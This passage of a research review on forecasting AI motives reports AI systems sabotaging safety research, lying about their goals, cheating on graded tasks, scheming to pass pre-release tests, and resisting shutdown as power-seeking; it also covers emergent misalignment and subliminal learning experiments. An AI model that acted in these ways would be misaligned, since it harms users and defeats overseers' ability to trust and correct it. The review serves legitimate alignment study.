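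The intended motive's influence relative to reward-seeking falls to 13/15 of its previous value each round. If it starts ten times as strong as reward-seeking, it is still 2.4 times as strong after ten rounds, but only about 0.6 times as strong after twenty. A flawed reward therefore doesn't rule out the intended motive, and a model whose training stops early may keep it. Mallen and Shlegeris expect that even dangerously capable models will fall short of the behaviour that earns the most reward. Training also can't reward a trick the model never tries, and they think many current models finish training without trying some tricks that would have earned more reward.

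The proposed priors favour different motives. A single general motive may take up fewer weights than a patchwork of many special ones. But narrow habits are quicker to compute, and a reward-seeker can skip the schemer's extra step of working out why reward is useful. A schemer that only earns reward throughout its training might even lose the unused parts of its reasoning and become a reward-seeker. Unfamiliar tasks favour general motives, because a patchwork may have no piece that fits them. If developers use only a handful of reward formulas, though, one narrow motive for each could be enough.

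Developers also test models before releasing them, which is a second round of selection. An agent that accepts rewards for harmful acts is likely to fail, so pure reward-seeking is no longer among the motives most likely to survive. A schemer wants to be released, so it has a reason to behave well during the tests. Testing could therefore remove the models that misbehave openly and leave those that hide it best, unless the tests can detect the deception.

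### Counting possible goals

One argument about priors is that scheming is likely because so many goals lead to it. Only one motive is to do what the developers intended, while a model that wanted paperclips, statues or any of countless other long-term goals would have a reason to behave as its developers want during training. Mallen and Shlegeris include this counting argument among their considerations and refer readers to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for the details.

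A reader of their post objected that such arguments are invalid unless they include the probability that a neural network will learn each goal. Suppose a million distant goals would lead to scheming, and training reaches each with a probability of one in a billion. Their combined probability is 0.1 percent, so a single goal that training reaches 20 percent of the time is 200 times as likely as all of them together. A count is informative only with a measure over networks, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible result of training.

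This objection seems decisive against the bare count. Reasoning from the same count, we would expect networks to rarely learn anything useful, because far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new data than succeed on it. Yet networks trained on real data usually do well on new examples of the same kind. A defender of the counting argument would need evidence that training does spread its probability widely over distant goals, and the number of goals is not evidence of that.

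### Characters learned from text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a more specific account of these starting inclinations. During pretraining, a network learns to predict text, and to predict the next words of a story well, it has to keep track of what each character knows and wants. For example, a character who is asked to write a colleague a reference may reply differently if he secretly wants the same job. Networks therefore learn to simulate many different people, fictional characters and machines, which the paper calls personas. In this account, a chatbot's answers are what one of these personas, the Assistant, would say.

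In full, the theory makes four claims. Pretraining gives the network a range of possible characters for the Assistant, some more probable than others. Later training acts as evidence about which character the Assistant is, because each example makes the characters who would have given that answer more probable relative to the rest. Training still leaves a range of characters, so an unusual conversation can bring out a different one. Finally, the Assistant's character largely determines how the finished system behaves, so a forecaster should ask what that character would do.

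Suppose developers want a chatbot to keep its instructions secret. It could reply "I can't share them", or it could pretend not to know of any. Say the network gives a probability of 95 percent to an honest Assistant and 5 percent to one that lies when convenient. If the honest character would feign ignorance 1 percent of the time and the liar 60 percent of the time, an example of feigned ignorance changes the probability of the liar to:

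(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.76

Each example in real training changes a network much less, but in the same direction. Both replies keep the secret and could earn the same reward, but the theory predicts that training on the lie will make the chatbot less honest about other things. Marks and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain emergent misalignment and why it largely disappears when the prompts in the training examples ask for the bad behaviour.

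### Evidence from inside the networks

If training builds the Assistant out of existing characters, researchers should find that the network uses the same internal machinery for both. They can look for it by breaking the network's activity into features, which are patterns that tend to appear when the text involves a particular concept. Marks and colleagues report that features found in a pretrained network usually still work after later training. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that were active when a network read about people with those traits. When they artificially strengthened one of these features, the Assistant began to show the corresponding trait.

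Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in networks' activity that measures how much a character resembles an AI assistant. The Assistant lies at one end, close to helpful human professionals. Pushing the activity toward the other end made models respond as if they were not AI assistants. The same direction existed before the networks were trained as assistants, which is good evidence that this training reuses an existing character type.

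Some behaviour also supports this view. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. It is hard to see how any training reward could have produced that goal, but it is common in stories about dangerous AI.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge a bias in this evidence. Features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that appear later, so researchers may be missing the later ones. Some features appear only after later training, though in one study they made up less than 1 percent of the total.

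### Is anyone behind the character?

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's agency, meaning its pursuit of preferred outcomes, comes from something other than the Assistant character. At one extreme, the network is an alien actor that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could drop the role. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. If the second view is right, a forecaster who fully understood the character could usually predict what the system would pursue.

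An intermediate possibility is a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob honestly doesn't know, so switching to him would deceive users without any character lying, and a researcher who looked only for dishonest characters would miss the deception.

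In one experiment, Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message instead of replying to it. The user was tossing a coin to choose between a task the model liked and a harmful one it disliked. The model gave an 88 percent probability to "heads", which led to the task it liked, and 1 percent to "tails". Across 50 versions of the test, the pretrained network typically favoured neither result. The Assistant's preferences had evidently affected the user's text, but this fits several views. The network may have preferences of its own, or the character's traits may carry over into everything the network writes.

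Networks that learn chess or Go only by playing against themselves become goal-directed without any human characters to imitate. Marks and colleagues therefore accept that much longer reinforcement learning could produce agency outside the Assistant character, although they had not noticed their theory becoming less useful in 2025, when such training expanded greatly. A reader of their post expected heavy reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant itself. Marks compared this possibility to the evolution of a bat's wing and a human arm, which come from the same ancestral limb but no longer look much alike.

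### A case on which the theories disagree

The two theories can be combined, because the characters a network learned in pretraining can serve as the priors that the behavioural selection model needs. But the theories differ on how far selection will override those characters. Suppose a coding agent is trained on flawed tasks where cheating earns full reward, and every task begins with an instruction never to cheat because cheating is wrong. After many rounds, the agent cheats regularly. Researchers then ask it for advice about a sick relative, in an ordinary conversation with no tests or scores.

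The persona selection model predicts the agent's behaviour from the sort of character that would cheat immediately after being told that cheating is wrong. Such a character is probably dishonest or malicious, so the agent's advice should get worse, and the instruction should make it worse still. The behavioural selection model predicts behaviour from what earned reward. Training rewarded cheating but not bad advice, so the agent should cheat wherever it sees a way to raise a score and otherwise behave much as before. The instruction should make little difference, because it did not change the reward.

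Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, ran a very similar experiment on two openly available models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5. Both learned to cheat, and also cheated on some kinds of task they had not seen in training. On tests of broader misbehaviour, such as sabotage and helping malicious users, they scored close to zero. When the researchers added a stern instruction against cheating partway through training, the rate of cheating fell briefly and then recovered, while scores on the broader tests hardly changed.

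This favours the behavioural selection model, but only moderately. Almost all the tasks involved software, so training may have done little to encourage the same behaviour elsewhere. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Black et al., 2026) found some broader misbehaviour in a similar experiment, although not in every model or run. The persona selection model might also explain the result. Recent training text contains many accounts of coding assistants that cheat but mean no harm, so cheating may now suggest that character instead of a villain.

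Yudelson and Ivanov concluded that their models had learned a set of tricks, which is closest to the patchwork outcome. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, then tested for a more general motive. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy read that the grader, the program that assigns rewards, likes one style of code and that the developers, say, prefer another. The second copy read the reverse. The measure is:

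grader gap = use of a style when the grader likes it − use of that style when the grader dislikes it

A model that uses the style 90 percent of the time in the first case and 20 percent in the second has a gap of 70 points. The gap was 86 points for the GPT-OSS model trained to cheat and 33 for the original model, so the trained model had apparently learned more than a set of tricks. The gap changed far less for Kimi K2.5. In a separate training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, the gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued.

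Selection for reward should produce this trend. But the measure doesn't show why a model sides with the grader. The model may want reward for its own sake or, like a schemer, as a means to something else, and these are the two motives a forecaster most needs to tell apart.

### Explaining results after they are known

A critic of the persona selection model argued that its supporters could have explained the absence of emergent misalignment just as easily as its presence. If so, the theory predicts neither result. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so supporters might have expected a model trained on such code to become a careless programmer and remain friendly. Marks replied that the training examples looked deliberate, and that the theory predicts only an increase in malice compared with the original model. The reply is reasonable, but the critic is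 right that predictions made in advance would be more convincing.

Another reader suggested that forecasts of which character a model will adopt could depend on how common the character is in the training text and how little the network would have to change to play it. Researchers could train a model on documents about John, who likes the beach, football and Renaissance art, and Sam, who likes the beach, basketball and Dutch painting. They would then train the model only to say that it likes the beach, and see which sport it prefers. By varying the number of documents about each man, they could measure how much text it takes for the model to adopt one character over the other.

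### Reflection and learning after release

Both theories focus on what training does to a model, but a model may also change its goals by thinking about them. People do this when they study philosophy or adopt an ideology, and they may end up with aims that neither their genes nor their upbringing directly rewarded. Oliver Habryka objected that the behavioural selection post leaves out reflection, which Habryka expects to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AI systems.

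Mallen largely agreed, writing in a May 2026 clarification that reflection might be the dominant cause of AI motivations and regretting not having stressed this earlier. The clarification compares AI with people, who get many of their motives from culture instead of natural selection. Mallen expects something similar once models can remember, learn and communicate over long periods, so their motives may keep changing after release. The theory can partly allow for this if forecasters specify the date they are predicting for and include whatever has selected the model's motives up to then. They would still need to know what the model will conclude when it reflects.

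Such conclusions may be hard to foresee. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, points out that two friends with almost the same values can disagree sharply when a philosophy class confronts them with strange thought experiments. Either friend might even answer differently after seeing a different film the night before. Training can also bias reflection. A model told to serve humanity might conclude that its own company should develop AI more slowly. Thinking about this would take time away from its assigned tasks, so training would favour a model that finds the company's plans agreeable.

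### How many possibilities forecasters keep open

Kokotajlo's forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, and predates both theories. It concerns an imagined model that can do the work of a research engineer. Kokotajlo and two co-authors of the scenario, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each estimated the probability that various kinds of goal would feature prominently in a correct account of the model's behaviour:

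| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals written in the developers' specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, including generally useful ends such as resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
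| Different goals in different circumstances | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Several goals weighed against one another | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The probabilities add up to more than 100 percent because a model can have several goals. Adding the first six rows shows that each of the three forecasters expects about two and a half of these kinds of goal to feature prominently, but they disagree about which ones. Kokotajlo considers reward ten times as likely as Larsen does, and Larsen gives 90 percent to "something else", which includes characters absorbed from science fiction and goals reached by moral reasoning.

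The forecasters' strongest point of agreement is that the model will probably pursue different goals in different circumstances. Kokotajlo compares this to a company that maximises profit but would set profit aside to help if a disaster struck next door. Someone who had watched the company only in normal years would correctly predict its next quarter but couldn't know how it would respond to a disaster.

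## How accurate are forecasts of what training will do to a language model?

Developers usually fine-tune a language model to change one thing, such as how well it writes code, but they sometimes change much more. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit research group Truthful AI fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model then behind most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for code. Each was paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) reports that the model learned to write insecure code, as the researchers expected, but also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who was fed up with their husband. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

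The model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on a set of eight questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a set of 48. GPT-4o without this training almost never gave such answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the researchers picked the eight questions after seeing that the answers were interesting, but had chosen the 48 in advance. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to how far the model had changed.

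Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on altered versions of the data. Owain Evans, Truthful AI's director, describes the results in *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. The misalignment disappeared when the code was secure, and mostly disappeared when the code was insecure but the user had asked for flawed examples for a computer security class. The effect apparently depended on the model giving flawed code to someone who had not asked for it. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often, so a loss of caution does not explain the effect.

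Later datasets had stronger effects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to between 27 and 35 percent of unrelated prompts.

### Did anyone foresee it?

Before publishing, Evans and colleagues asked some people to predict the result without telling them it was surprising, and those people did not expect it. Evans calls this "a little survey", so it is weak evidence about researchers in general, but he also knew of no theory that had predicted the effect. His team found it by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. The model trained on insecure code rated its own alignment with human values at only 40 out of 100. When they then asked it for a napalm recipe, it refused, and it gave malicious answers only when they moved on to innocent questions.

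Once the effect was known, researchers could look for it elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a Claude model to write code, using reinforcement learning close to the company's normal process, but included some tasks on which the model could get a high score by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding. When the researchers had it help with real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. In its private reasoning, it sometimes described its real goal as maximizing reward, then told the user its goal was to be helpful and harmless.

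This extrapolation from Betley's result succeeded, but it would have failed for the models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained to cheat, which showed almost no broader misbehaviour. Knowing about emergent misalignment also did not prevent an accident at Anthropic. To measure what its systems could do without safeguards, the company internally uses some models that answer every request, including dangerous ones. According to Evans, these models also had some malicious tendencies that Anthropic had not intended.

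### When the data look harmless

Evans's group also fine-tuned a model on 90 facts about a person's tastes and life, such as a favourite composer. Each fact was innocent and fitted many people, but together they fitted only Adolf Hitler. The model began to call itself Hitler and to express his political views, which were not in the training data. The group also trained models to use nineteenth-century names for birds. Some of these models then behaved as if it were the nineteenth century, and named the electric telegraph as a recent invention. The researchers did not intend this, and they do not know why it happens in some models and not in others.

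A careful reader might recognise Hitler from the 90 facts, but no reader could have predicted the result of an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025) from the training data alone. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed anything that might refer to owls and fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. The student showed a preference for owls about 60 percent of the time. They called this subliminal learning.

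The transfer works best when teacher and student come from the same original model. Numbers from a GPT model did not pass the preference for owls to a Llama model, so the numbers probably contain no hidden reference to owls that any model could detect. Evans tentatively suggests that the change that gives a model this preference also slightly alters which numbers it produces. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to produce those numbers shifts in a similar direction, and so acquires the preference too.

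*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect also depends on how the student is trained. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's size depends on a number called its rank. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights has 16 million entries, but a rank-8 addition to it has only 2 × 4,000 × 8 = 64,000 adjustable numbers. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect faded at much lower or higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

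The instructions given before a conversation also mattered. Nief and colleagues trained students with the Qwen model's standard opening instruction. When they kept that instruction during testing, the best student named wolves in 50 percent of its answers, compared with 9 percent before training. Without the instruction, the figure was 13 percent. The researchers conclude that subliminal learning is fragile. It may be less so in the OpenAI models, where Cloud and colleagues found it most reliably, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Still, a forecaster would evidently need to know what the data contain, where they came from and how the developer will train on them.

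### A benchmark for forecasts

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first large test of such predictions. It has more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. For each question, the forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make one kind of misbehaviour clearly more common.

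Ten of the datasets each contain subtle examples of one kind of misbehaviour in one field, such as overconfident financial forecasts. Six contain correct answers about subjects like astronomy and law. The other sixteen come from two real collections of training data, and the researchers mixed flawed examples into ten of them.

To find out what training had done, Chen and colleagues gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions about each misbehaviour, 20 times each, before and after fine-tuning. One of the four options was always misaligned. They counted a misbehaviour as having emerged if the model chose that option significantly more often after training, and if the increase was larger than harmless training would normally cause:

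threshold = average increase after harmless training + (*K* × standard deviation of those increases)

They chose *K* separately for each model so that harmless training would rarely cross the threshold. Suppose harmless training raises a model's rate by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and *K* is 3. An increase must then exceed 1.1 points to cross the threshold.

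The final test used 426 questions about the five most capable models and nine datasets. Chen and colleagues fitted their own method only to results from weaker models and other datasets. The misbehaviour emerged in 95 of the 426 cases, or 22 percent.

The main measure, AUROC, shows how well a forecaster ranks cases. It is the probability that the forecaster thought the misbehaviour more likely in a randomly chosen case where it emerged than in a randomly chosen case where it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives 60 and 30 percent to two cases where it emerged, and 40 and 10 percent to two where it did not. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

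| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model itself, asked what the training will do to it | 0.45 |
| Leading models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on earlier cases | 0.68 |
| How often each misbehaviour emerged in earlier cases | 0.71 |
| Leading models, shown results from weaker models | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Four signals combined | 0.80 |

Leading models that read 100 of the training examples made worse forecasts than those based simply on how common each misbehaviour had been. Models were also poor at forecasting the effects of their own training, but they were weaker models than the other forecasters, so this does not show that they lack special insight into themselves.

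### How the four signals work

In Chen and colleagues' own method, one language model samples the dataset and writes a short report on any flawed patterns. Another reads the report and scores how consistently the data push towards each misbehaviour. The method then combines:

- the base rate, which is how often this misbehaviour emerged in earlier training runs;
- coherence, the score for how consistently the data push towards this misbehaviour;
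- breadth, the dataset's highest coherence score for any misbehaviour;
- the starting rate, which is how often the model chose the misaligned answers before training.

Each signal counts as the number of standard deviations above or below its average:

log-odds = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate + 2.40 × breadth − 0.50 × coherence − 0.19 × starting rate

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that the misbehaviour emerges divided by the chance that it doesn't. If every signal is average, the log-odds is −1.97, which corresponds to a probability of 12 percent. If breadth and coherence are both one standard deviation above average, the probability rises to 48 percent. If the misbehaviour is also one standard deviation more common than average, the probability rises to 71 percent.

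The weight on coherence is negative because breadth and coherence are nearly equal in most cases, not because pushing a model towards deception makes deception less likely. Chen and colleagues checked this by removing coherence, and the forecasts were just as good. The large weight on breadth is more informative, as it reflects the fact that datasets that cause one kind of misbehaviour usually cause several.

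The method's AUROC was 0.80, and its balanced accuracy was 69.7 percent. Balanced accuracy is the share of yes-or-no forecasts that would be correct if the misbehaviour emerged in half the cases. Without this adjustment, a forecaster who always said no would be right 78 percent of the time and would seem better than one who had learned something. When asked directly, GPT-5.6 Sol had a balanced accuracy of 48.8 percent and Claude Fable 5 had 51.0 percent.

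Chen and colleagues also calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the misbehaviour emerged and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The combined method scored 0.134, a modest improvement on the score of about 0.17 from forecasting 22 percent, the overall rate of emergence, for every case. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals, ranked the cases almost as well as the combined method but scored 0.206 because its probabilities were less accurate.

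### What the benchmark leaves out

The method mostly predicts how dangerous a dataset is, and predicts little about how a particular model will respond to it. Its only signal that depends on the model, the starting rate, has a small weight. Yet up to 40 percent of the variation in the benchmark's training results came from the particular combination of model and dataset, although some of this is noise.

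The outcomes are also answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not match what a model does in conversation. Chen and colleagues tested this by using their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. On multiple-choice questions, this reduced the misalignment that training added to four models by at most about one percentage point. For one of them, GPT-4.1, deleting the same number of examples at random worked better. In longer, open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the filtering was not clearly better than leaving the data alone.

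Every dataset had 1,000 examples, and all the training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether anyone could have forecast the effects of the reinforcement learning in the Anthropic experiment. Each question also specifies which misbehaviour the forecaster should consider. Truthful AI's researchers had no such hint in 2025, and a developer won't have one if a model acquires a tendency that nobody has thought of.

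### Predicting strong models from weak ones

A developer could also fine-tune a weaker model on the same data and observe the results. When Chen and colleagues gave three leading models a table of such results, the AUROC of their forecasts rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model, and including more than about seven did not help further.

For insecure code, this approach could have badly misled researchers. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, showed no misalignment after the same training unless the researchers asked it for code. Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on secure and insecure code. They counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure version behaved significantly worse than the secure one. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights,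 met this condition in both of their training runs. Three others met it in one run.

Evans suggests that a weak model may not understand what is wrong with giving flawed code to an unsuspecting beginner. If so, size should matter less when the harm is easier to recognise, and training on bad medical advice does affect smaller models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship between size and misalignment. A forecaster who relies on a weak model therefore needs reason to think it can recognise what is wrong with the data.

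Forecasts based on an earlier stage of the same model's training can also be wrong. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the largest model showed almost no misalignment for the first eight of 40 training steps, by which time it had learned 93 percent of what it would learn about writing insecure code. Its behaviour then deteriorated sharply. Anyone who extended the trend from those eight steps would have forecast a safe model. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers should stop training early. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the new skill.

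### Is the effect really surprising?

Schreiber and Goldstein regard emergent misalignment as an avoidable result of training for too long. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that it is also predictable, because a model's behaviour changes most on prompts that resemble its training data.

To measure resemblance, they ran prompts through each model before the harmful training and recorded the network's activity as lists of numbers. They averaged the lists for the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from that average:

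distance = 1 − cosine similarity

The distance is 0 if two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The researchers then trained the models on insecure code or bad advice and had another model score how evil their answers were. The average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A correlation of −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less evil answers, and 0 would mean no relationship.

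This figure makes prediction look easier than it is. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, and calculated the correlation from those averages, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. They also chose which layer of each network to report after seeing which gave the best correlation, although many other layers showed the same pattern. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) predicted scores for individual questions from a network's activity before the harmful training. Its formula, fitted to the scores of other questions, accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the variation.

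The two papers are compatible because Li and colleagues explain where misalignment will appear in a model that becomes misaligned, while Schreiber and Goldstein examine whether it will appear at all. Neither paper shows that researchers should have foreseen the original result, since both teams already knew about emergent misalignment when they looked for patterns in it. Chen and colleagues also knew about it, but they did not use the test results to fit their method, so their paper is better evidence that people can now forecast new cases.

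Some of the patterns are still useful to forecasters. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code with the same content, training on the code version caused much less misalignment. Across the datasets they reformatted, the rate fell by about half on average. Forecasters must consider the form of the data as well as how harmful it is. Harmless data can also have an effect. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), models trained to express odd tastes in art or a liking for toilet humour gave misaligned answers about 5 percent of the time, close to the rate for insecure code on Betley's larger set of questions.

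Li and colleagues also found that telling a model to act evil made it do so on both near and distant prompts. They take this as evidence against explaining emergent misalignment as a change of character. It is evidence against a complete change, but the persona selection model also allows for a mixture of characters, with different prompts bringing out different ones.

### Inoculation prompting

The computer security class result suggested a way to prevent the problem. If a model becomes malicious because it treats insecure code as a sign of bad intent, giving the code another explanation during training should prevent this. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and removed it after training. The model still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers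 to other questions. The same instruction also worked for training data on cheating and on odd tastes in art.

In a simpler experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When each example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English when the instruction was removed. The instruction already made Spanish likely, so training did little to change which language the model used without it.

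This explanation implies that the instructions that most strongly produce the unwanted behaviour before training should also best prevent the model from learning it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in five cases, in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. In four of them, the correlation between the two effects was between 0.57 and 0.90. A developer can measure the first effect before any training, and so can forecast the second with little compute. In the fifth case, none of the instructions made the model cheat before training, so the researchers could not use the rule to choose between them, although some worked well.

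Small changes in wording can weaken the method. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that instructions often failed to produce the harmful behaviour, perhaps because models refuse harmful requests, and that asking the model to play a villainous adviser worked better.

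The unwanted behaviour can also survive inoculation. Tan and colleagues could still bring it out with certain instructions after training, and Evans's group found that it tends to return when a conversation resembles the original data. The group saw something similar after mixing harmful data with harmless data. They trained a model on mostly normal recipes, but those with fish or seafood included a poisonous ingredient. The model gave sensible advice about making money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry. Inoculation therefore lets developers predict a model's behaviour better in ordinary conversations than across all conversations.

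### Has the model acquired a goal?

Most of these experiments show a change in how a model tends to respond, not a system that steers towards an outcome. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o praised Nazis, recommended dangerous pastimes and said it wanted to kill people, but most of its answers were still normal, and the bad ones served no common purpose. A student model that names owls as its favourite animal has a preference, but nobody has shown that it would act to obtain owls. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in different ways, so even an accurate forecast of the rate would not identify a goal.

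The Anthropic model is a stronger candidate for having a goal. It sabotaged research during a real task and gave users a false account of its aims, which suggests it was choosing actions for their effects. Researchers could test for a goal by changing the effects of those actions. Suppose a user tells a misaligned model, "I always do the opposite of what you recommend." If the model has the goal of harming the user, it should start giving good advice, whereas if it has only learned to give bad advice, it should continue to do so.

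## Can self-preservation and the pursuit of resources be predicted in any system?

Steinhardt and Gall both expected complex systems to try to survive and grow, whatever else they pursue. If they are right, a forecaster could predict these two goals without knowing a system's parts, training or purpose. One argument is that selection removes systems that fail to sustain themselves. Another is that survival and resources help a system achieve almost any other goal. These arguments apply to different systems and need different evidence, though people often treat them as one.

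### Survivors and newcomers

Suppose 1,000 firms start in the same year. Half are cautious, with a 5 percent chance of failing each year, and half are bold, with a 20 percent chance. After 20 years, about 179 cautious firms and 6 bold ones remain. A new firm is still as likely to be bold as cautious, but someone who studied only the survivors would find that 97 percent were cautious and might wrongly conclude that firms naturally put survival first.

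Selection therefore supports predictions about systems that have survived conditions that destroyed others, such as old companies, government bureaus and species. A newly trained AI model has no such history. Training selects for reward rather than survival, and developers would probably not release a model that openly refused to stop during testing. Selection would favour self-preservation more directly if AI programs copied themselves and competed for computers to run on.

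### Why staying in operation is useful

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the argument from usefulness in 2008. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) combined it with the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom argued that some instrumental goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them, including agents whose final goals we don't know. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Bostrom's candidates for such goals include survival, resources, better technology, greater intelligence and keeping one's final goals unchanged.

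Chess shows how such a forecast can work. Most of us cannot predict a strong program's next move, but we can predict that it will not give away its queen for nothing, because a queen helps with almost any plan. Unlike the argument from selection, this reasoning works for a program that has never played before, but it applies only to systems that choose actions for their effects.

### Counting final states

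Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to put the argument on a mathematical footing. A toy case shows the idea. An agent can let its developers switch it off, which leads to a single final state, Off. Or it can stay on and choose any of three other final states, A, B and C. We don't know what the agent values, so we draw the value of each state independently from the same distribution. The agent is patient, so it cares only about the state in which it will spend the rest of time. Each of the four states is equally likely to be the best one:

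probability that staying on is best = 3/4

If staying on led to 99 final states instead of three, the probability would be 99/100.

Turner and colleagues' proof considers every way of rearranging any set of values among the states, so it doesn't depend on a particular distribution. If the values are 10, 6, 3 and 1, there are 24 arrangements. The off state receives the 10 in six of them, so staying on is best in the other 18. In Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost reaches one "game over" state, while a player who survives can go on to thousands of other situations. For most possible goals in the game, the best policy therefore avoids dying immediately, although most of those goals have nothing to do with the usual score.

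"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as, roughly, the average value of the best outcome an agent can reach from its current position, across many possible goals. Suppose an agent can either be switched off or stay on and choose among three states. If each state's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, being off is worth 0.5 on average, and the best of the three states is worth 0.75. Staying on therefore gives the agent more power.

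The result depends on how much the agent values later rewards. Suppose the agent must pass through a corridor before it reaches A, B or C. If it cares only about its next step, it compares Off with the corridor, and each is equally likely to be better.

Turner and colleagues also conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they do not prove it.

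### What the count leaves out

State A, like every other individual state, is also best only a quarter of the time. Turner and colleagues point out that a robot with such a goal would tend not to stand forever in any particular spot in a room. The theorem doesn't show that the agent has any special reason to avoid Off. Even an agent that chose its final state at random would stay on three times in four.

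Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, turns this into an objection. In his example, developers replace Off with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland contains 1,000 states, the best state will lie there 1,000 times out of 1,003. Developers could then make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see little difference between ways of counting sheep, then the number of states was a poor guide to begin with. A defender could count only states that the agent values differently, but the forecaster would then need to know something about those values, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

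Thorstad also objects that agents don't get their values by shuffling. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values swapped. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more arrangements of values that favour a crime, but it doesn't make this person more likely to commit one. The argument that scheming is likely because many goals lead to it has the same weakness. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to choose good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the theorem does not support this claim about developers' skill.

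### Optimal agents and trained agents

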